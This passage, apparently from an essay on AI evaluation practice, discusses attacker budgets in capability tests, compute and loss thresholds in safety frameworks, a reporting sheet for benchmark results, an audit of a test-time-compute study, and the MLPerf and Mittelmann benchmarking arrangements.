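5. Which tools, software and feedback the model had, and how long the testers spent improving them.
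6. Whether users will get the parameters or only access through the developer's servers.
7. What an attacker could spend, and how easily the attacker can tell a successful attempt from a failed one.

Capability test reports usually leave out the attacker's budget. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, each attempt in the test would cost $5. An attacker with $100,000 could afford 20,000 attempts of that length, or 200 attempts of 100 million tokens each. A government with $10 million could afford a hundred times as many.

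Simply repeating the test can't rule out success by such an attacker. Suppose the developer wants the attacker to have less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once in 20,000 attempts. The success rate per attempt would have to be below 1 − 0.95^(1/20,000), or about one in 390,000. To show that with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 1.2 million failures in a row, at a cost of $5.8 million. In general, if both pay the same price per attempt, the number of failures needed is this multiple of the attacker's number of attempts:

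ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) ≈ 58

The developer would have to spend 58 times as much as the attacker.

The calculation changes if the attacker has to pay to check each attempt. An attacker who breaks into a network knows at once that the attempt worked, but one who asks for a pathogen recipe has to test it in a laboratory. If each check costs $2,000, $100,000 pays for only about 50 attempts. The success rate then has to be below about one in 1,000, which the developer can show with roughly 2,900 failures, for about $15,000. This assumes the developer can grade recipes cheaply, which may be the hardest part.

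For hacking, the developer can learn more from partial progress than from repetition. These are invented results for 20 attempts at each budget:

| Tokens per attempt | Complete attacks | Average steps completed (of 32) | Cost of 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 | 4 | $100 |
| 10 million | 0 | 9 | $1,000 |
| 100 million | 0 | 15 | $10,000 |

The model failed in every row, but it completed 5 or 6 more steps with each tenfold increase in tokens. If it kept gaining 6, it would complete all 32 steps with about 70 billion tokens, which would cost $340,000. This extrapolates over nearly three tenfold increases, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The trend is still a good reason not to call the model safe. That reason would be much weaker if the model had completed 4, 5 and 5 steps.

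I would read the table as showing no complete attack up to 100 million tokens, with progress still rising. This could support releasing the model on the developer's own servers, with spending limits and monitoring of accounts that use billions of tokens on network attacks. It gives much weaker support for publishing the parameters, because attackers could then run the model without limits and fine-tune it, and the $340,000 cost would fall to $170,000 once the price of running the model halved.

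A limit of 1 million tokens would also have hidden abilities on AISI's The Last Ones, which no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

### How laboratories and institutes state budgets

Developers' safety frameworks have used compute mainly to decide when to test. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) called for evaluations after every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for them after every sixfold increase, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase. All three companies have since revised these documents.

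Effective compute includes an estimate of algorithmic progress, so these triggers were less exact than they looked. If physical compute stays the same, a fourfold increase in effective compute takes 22 months when algorithms improve 2.1 times a year and 7 months when they improve 10 times a year. A developer could take either rate from the literature. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also had a trigger based on elapsed time and progress in fine-tuning, which would limit the effect of a bad estimate.

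None of these frameworks sets a token budget for the tests themselves. Anthropic's policy did ask testers to show that the model fails even when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, asks for elicitation that matches what misusers could realistically do, and for enough compute to allow long runs and repeats. That is the right principle, but two developers could follow it with budgets that differ a hundredfold.

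Most of the published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked also gave no token limit, although AISI states the limits on its own tests. A regulator could fix this with a one-sentence rule requiring developers to give the token limit and the number of attempts next to every result they cite in a safety report.

Some laboratories would rather limit capability by a measure other than compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers pause at agreed levels of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Developers would go past each level only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve. Unlike a FLOP count, loss reflects better algorithms.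 But as Kaplan notes, it leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models much of their skill at coding and science. Loss also depends on the text used to measure it, so two developers could compare their figures only if they used the same hidden text.

### What the rules would cost

Running the 100-million-token row of the example on 50 tasks would cost $500,000. That is about 3% of the $14.4 million cost of a 10^25 training run, and well under 1% of the cost of a 10^26 run. But a company that has spent $200,000 on fine-tuning an open model might be unable to afford it. A regulator could first require a small random sample of tasks at the largest budget, and require the full set only if the model makes progress on the sample.

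Developers will also try to game the rules, and a sharp threshold encourages this. A company can stop a run at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, move some of the work into a teacher model, or let a partner do the final training. An error range around the threshold deals with runs stopped just short of it, and a rule on which compute counts deals with teacher models. Joint training needs a rule on who is responsible for the model. Developers can also manipulate test results, for example by setting a low token limit or using an agent program with poor tools, and only an outside tester with its own software can reliably catch this.

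Legal certainty conflicts with accuracy. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology has to consider whether a company can tell in advance that a definition covers it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A FLOP threshold does well on the first two. A threshold based on test results does badly on the first, because a developer can't test a model it hasn't trained. This is the best argument for keeping both, with compute determining who must test and the test results determining what happens next. Changes to the threshold could take effect a year after they are announced, so that no company's duties change during a training run.

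McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing Anthropic's figures hurts the company competitively, but decided that the issue had become too important for secrecy. Other developers may disagree, but they don't need to publish exact numbers. They could report the numbers confidentially to a regulator and publicly state only which range the model falls in. That would be enough to apply the threshold and would reveal little about the recipe. Regulators would also need staff who can check the reports, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trust but Verify* that California still has to improve its ability to evaluate models.

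## Report a comparison so that others can check it

In a footnote to their 1995 guidelines, Barr and colleagues mention several published results for heuristics that nobody had been able to reproduce. The solutions were no longer available, so nobody could tell whether the heuristics had done so well or someone had mistyped a number. For a travelling salesman tour, a list of the cities in order would have been enough to check the result.

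To check a benchmark score for an AI system, readers need to know the budget, the protocol and the tuning as well as the answers, because the score depends on all of them. The tester knows the budget, protocol and tuning at the time of the test and can usually describe them on one page.

### A reporting sheet

The sheet below draws on the guidelines of Barr and colleagues, the principle "Report the Full Story" in Johnson's guide, and a record that Emadi (2026) proposes in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, a review of the evidence on where AI developers should spend their resources.

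| Entry | What the tester writes | What its absence can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Capability level, efficiency gain, rate of progress or threshold, and the rival system | Which compute figure would test the claim |
| Model versions | Exact versions and dates, including any model that grades or selects answers | A change of model between runs |
| Test set | Version, number of tasks, and any tasks removed | A favourable subset, or tasks with known faults |
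| Protocol | Tools, attempts, feedback, stopping rule, and how the system picks its final answer | Help that a user would not have |
| Budget and unit | The limit, the amount used, and any costs left out | Spending in a part of the system that nobody counted |
| Runs | Runs per task and the spread of results | A lucky run |
| Unfinished runs | How many, where they stopped, and how they scored | Failures missing from the average |
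| Tuning | Prompts, hours and compute spent on each side | A rival that nobody tried to make strong |
| Raw results | Score, tokens and answer for every run | Mistakes that outsiders could have found |

A blank entry for a resource could mean that the amount used was zero, unknown or deliberately excluded. Emadi's rule is to write "unknown" or "excluded" and explain how the gap could affect the comparison. Johnson particularly objects to missing running times. Authors give various reasons for omitting them, but he thinks the real reason is usually that recording them takes a little extra work or that the program is embarrassingly slow.

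A report should give both the compute limit and the compute used, because a system may stop long before its limit. One very long run can also distort the average. If 99 runs use 100,000 tokens each and one uses 10 million, the average is about 200,000, and the one long run makes up about half the total.

Johnson notes that some authors also understate compute by reporting only the time at which a search first found its best solution, although the program ran for much longer. This in effect times a "clairvoyant" program that knows in advance how well it will ever do. Suppose an agent submits its best answer after 2 million tokens and keeps working until it has used 10 million. The compute to report is 10 million tokens, unless the agent had a way to learn that its answer was right. Barr and colleagues call it unethical to make long runs first and then devise a self-serving stopping rule. A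 tester who picks the token limit after seeing the budget curves does the same thing.

Johnson wants authors who report averages to also give the number of instances and runs, and some information about the spread. He also objects to false precision. If a model solves 45 of 100 tasks, the standard error is about 5 points, so a half-point difference from another model could easily be due to chance. He wants authors to point out strange results even when they can't explain them, because the cause may be a bug or an important discovery. One such result would be a model that scores lower with a larger budget.

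Barr and colleagues ask researchers to publish code, input and output files, and complete solutions. AI testers can't publish tasks that must stay secret, but they can publish token counts and scores immediately and release the answers when they retire the tasks.

### Three gaps that recur

Emadi's review, whose literature search closed on 9 September 2026, finds the same three gaps in research on training, reasoning, document retrieval, verification and agents.

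One is to count success before the system has chosen an answer. Many studies generate, say, 100 answers and count a question as solved if any of them is right, which researchers call coverage. A user gets one answer, so the useful figure is:

accuracy of the returned answer = coverage × chance of picking a right answer when there is one

Emadi gives an invented example with a budget of 12 units. Each candidate answer costs 1 unit and is right 20% of the time. A cheap selector costs 0.1 units per candidate and picks a right answer 65% of the time when there is one. A better selector costs 0.8 units and does so 95% of the time. The cheap selector leaves room for ten candidates and the better one for six:

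| Selector | Candidates | Coverage | Accuracy of the returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 10 | 89% | 58% |
| Better | 6 | 74% | 70% |

A study that gave only coverage would favour the wrong system.

Another gap is giving the system information it won't have in use, such as an answer key. The last is leaving out some of the compute, such as that used to train the model that selects answers. Even careful studies have such gaps. Emadi notes that McFadyen and colleagues didn't count the tokens used by the model that judged whether an agent was repeating itself, though they disclosed this.

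Emadi gives no percentage for how common these gaps are, because the review covers a chosen sample of studies and not a census.

### An audit of one claim

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, studied how a model should use extra compute on a question. The usual method is best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers independently and a second model, the verifier, picks one. Snell and colleagues also tried having the model revise its answer repeatedly, and having it search step by step while the verifier scored each step.

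"Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters" reports that the best method depended on how hard the question was for the model. The experiments sorted questions into five difficulty groups, used the best method for each group, and compared the result with using best-of-N on every question. With revisions, 64 samples per question did better than 256 samples of best-of-N. With search, 16 samples nearly matched 64 samples of best-of-N. Both methods used a quarter as many samples as best-of-N.

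Emadi audited the conference edition, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025). These are the entries that matter most:

| Entry | What Snell and colleagues report | What is missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | An efficiency gain over best-of-N | "More than 4×" in the abstract, "up to 4×" in the results, and 2 to 4 times in the 2024 discussion |
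| Test set | 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark | Evidence from other kinds of task |
| Protocol | Accuracy of the single returned answer | The headline version sorts questions with the answer key |
| Budget and unit | Samples per question, and FLOP for a comparison with a larger model | The 2,048 samples per question used for sorting |
| Runs | Average accuracy | Emadi found no uncertainty intervals in the sections inspected |
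| Tuning | Methods chosen on one half of the questions and tested on the other, then the reverse | The compute for training the verifier and the model that revises |

The success measure is sound because Snell and colleagues score only the returned answer. They also chose the methods on one set of questions and tested them on another, which prevents one common kind of overfitting.

The answer key is a problem, but the study partly addresses it. It used the key to sort questions by how often the model answered each one correctly in 2,048 attempts. A system in use couldn't do that, so the study repeated the experiment with the verifier's scores in place of the key. The savings were similar for revisions, and for search they were similar at small budgets but shrank at larger ones. The gain therefore doesn't depend entirely on the answer key, and anyone who cites the study should cite the result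 obtained without it.

The missing cost is more serious. Emadi offers a simple test for such omissions. If system A appears cheaper than B by an amount S, then A is still no more expensive after all costs as long as:

A's omitted costs − B's omitted costs ≤ S

In the revision experiment, the method appears to save 192 samples per question by using 64 instead of the 256 used by best-of-N. But sorting the questions by difficulty took another 2,048 samples per question, which brings the total to 2,112, about eight times that of best-of-N. Snell and colleagues state that they did not count the sorting samples. They suggest that a system could use the same samples both to judge difficulty and to answer the question, or that developers could train a model to predict difficulty directly. Either might work, but sorting would have to take less compute than 192 samples per question to save anything,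 and no more than 64 to halve the total. In the search experiment, it would have to take less than 48 to save anything.

Emadi also counts the compute for training the verifier and the revising model as an omission that could erase the saving. That seems too harsh for the comparison with best-of-N, because the baseline used the same verifier and, in the revision experiment, sampled from the same revising model, so the training compute appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. It would matter to a developer choosing between the new method and plain best-of-N without a revising model.

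They also matter in the study's other comparison, where the small model with extra compute was compared with a model about 14 times larger that answered each question once. With revisions, the small model's accuracy ranged from 27.8% better to 37.2% worse in relative terms, depending on the difficulty of the questions and how much the developer expected to use the model after training. The 2025 edition doubles the FLOP counted per generated token to include the verifier, and the ratios of use to training at which the comparison holds are half those in the 2024 edition (0.08, 0.40 and 11 instead of 0.16, 0.79 and 22). Anyone quoting these figures therefore needs to say which edition they come from.

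For one model on one set of mathematics problems, matching the method to the difficulty of the question gave the same accuracy with as few as a quarter of the samples when the difficulty was already known. This doesn't show that a working system would save compute, because nobody had tested a way to find the difficulty using little compute.

### Developers, competitors or a neutral tester

A completed sheet helps only if its entries are true. Developers know best how to run their own systems, but they gain the most from a favourable result. A neutral tester has less to gain but knows less about how to run each system, as Hans Mittelmann's long-running comparisons of optimisation software show.

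*Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann 2019, updated for a talk in March 2026) gives the history of solver withdrawals from Mittelmann's benchmarks. The first was in 2007, when the owner of the solver XPRESS asked him to leave it out after he published a comparison with CPLEX. FICO later bought XPRESS and in 2010 asked him to include it again.

The larger dispute began at the 2018 annual meeting of INFORMS, the American operations research society. Gurobi had used Mittelmann's tables in its advertising for years, and Mittelmann had just tested the solvers on the 240 instances of a new edition of MIPLIB. At the meeting, Gurobi claimed that he had used a particular 99 of those instances, and that its solver was 2.69 times as fast as CPLEX and 5.51 times as fast as XPRESS on them. Gurobi apologised on the last day. IBM, which owned CPLEX, and FICO, which owned XPRESS, then asked Mittelmann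 to remove their results from all his benchmarks. He removed Gurobi's too, and restored selected ones in late November 2019. Before the dispute, CPLEX had been in 15 of his 22 benchmarks, and Gurobi and XPRESS in 13 each.

Gurobi left for good in August 2024, and another solver, MindOpt, followed on 24 December, according to Mittelmann's website. Gurobi said that many of the test sets were too small by current standards. It also said that the administrators lacked the time and resources to validate solutions and to detect solvers tuned to the test, particularly now that developers use machine learning for tuning. Gurobi is an interested party, but the second complaint is plausible for a service run from one university department.

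Mittelmann does check for such tuning. In one linear programming benchmark, 16 of the 65 instances are hidden. In another, he shuffles the rows and columns of the MIPLIB instances, which leaves the mathematical problems unchanged. In results from the 2025 INFORMS meeting, the solver OptVerse was slightly faster than its rival COPT. After he reshuffled the instances with a new random seed, COPT was 1.72 times as fast as OptVerse. This reversal is consistent with tuning to the old shuffle, although differences between software versions could also have contributed.

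A neutral tester can catch problems that vendors would not report, but only with the vendors' cooperation, which they can withdraw when the results no longer suit them. Mittelmann concluded in 2019 that users would again have to run their own benchmarks.

In MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software run by MLCommons, companies run the tests themselves and their competitors check the results. The September 2025 round had a record 27 submitters (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results*, 2025). Entrants in the closed division must use the same model and input data and meet the same accuracy requirements. The open division gives them more freedom, but its results aren't directly comparable (AIwire, 2025).

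MLPerf's submission rules, as they stood in 2024, set out how the checking works:

1. Every company submits its code, run scripts, result logs and a description of its machine by the same deadline.
2. In the first week of review, the companies file objections to one another's entries, and auditors report their results.
3. In the second week, the companies answer the objections and a committee rules on them.
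4. In the third week, they correct their code and results, or withdraw them.
5. MLCommons publishes the results in the fourth week.

Each company has one vote on the committee, and it may vote on disputes about its own entry. The rules call this a "balance of interests", since the other voters are its competitors. Competitors make good reviewers because they understand the technology and want to find faults, but they may be less willing to object to a practice they all share.

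The rules also have two weaknesses. The companies see a summary of everyone's results on the day of submission and can still withdraw their own almost three weeks later, so the published tables may lack results that looked bad. The committee may also let a fault stand for that round if it changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect the order of the competitors, so a published speed may be slightly off.

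MLCommons controls how companies advertise their results, which Mittelmann could not do. Under its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, a company may compare an MLPerf result only with a compatible MLPerf result, and must point out differences in version, division, number of chips and whether MLCommons has verified the result. A similar rule for solvers would have forbidden Gurobi's 2018 claim. Some companies do more than the rules require. For example, *Reproducing the AMD MLPerf Inference v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) gives AMD's instructions for repeating its results on other vendors' systems.

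AI capability tests need a mixture of the two arrangements. MLPerf can show every entrant the code and the questions, but in a capability test developers won't show competitors their prompts and agent software, and the questions must stay hidden from everyone who trains a model. A neutral body could hold the questions and see the confidential material. Developers could choose the settings for their own models, and competitors could object to the protocol and the reporting sheets before publication. The neutral body should announce withdrawals along with the results.

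The neutral body would not have to repeat every run. Suppose a developer has wrongly marked 10% of its model's answers as correct. An auditor who checks 30 answers picked at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9^30). If only 5% are wrongly marked, the auditor must check 59 answers for a 95% chance. Checking recorded answers takes far less compute than running the model again, but it can't reveal runs that the developer left out. The neutral body should therefore log the runs itself, as they happen.
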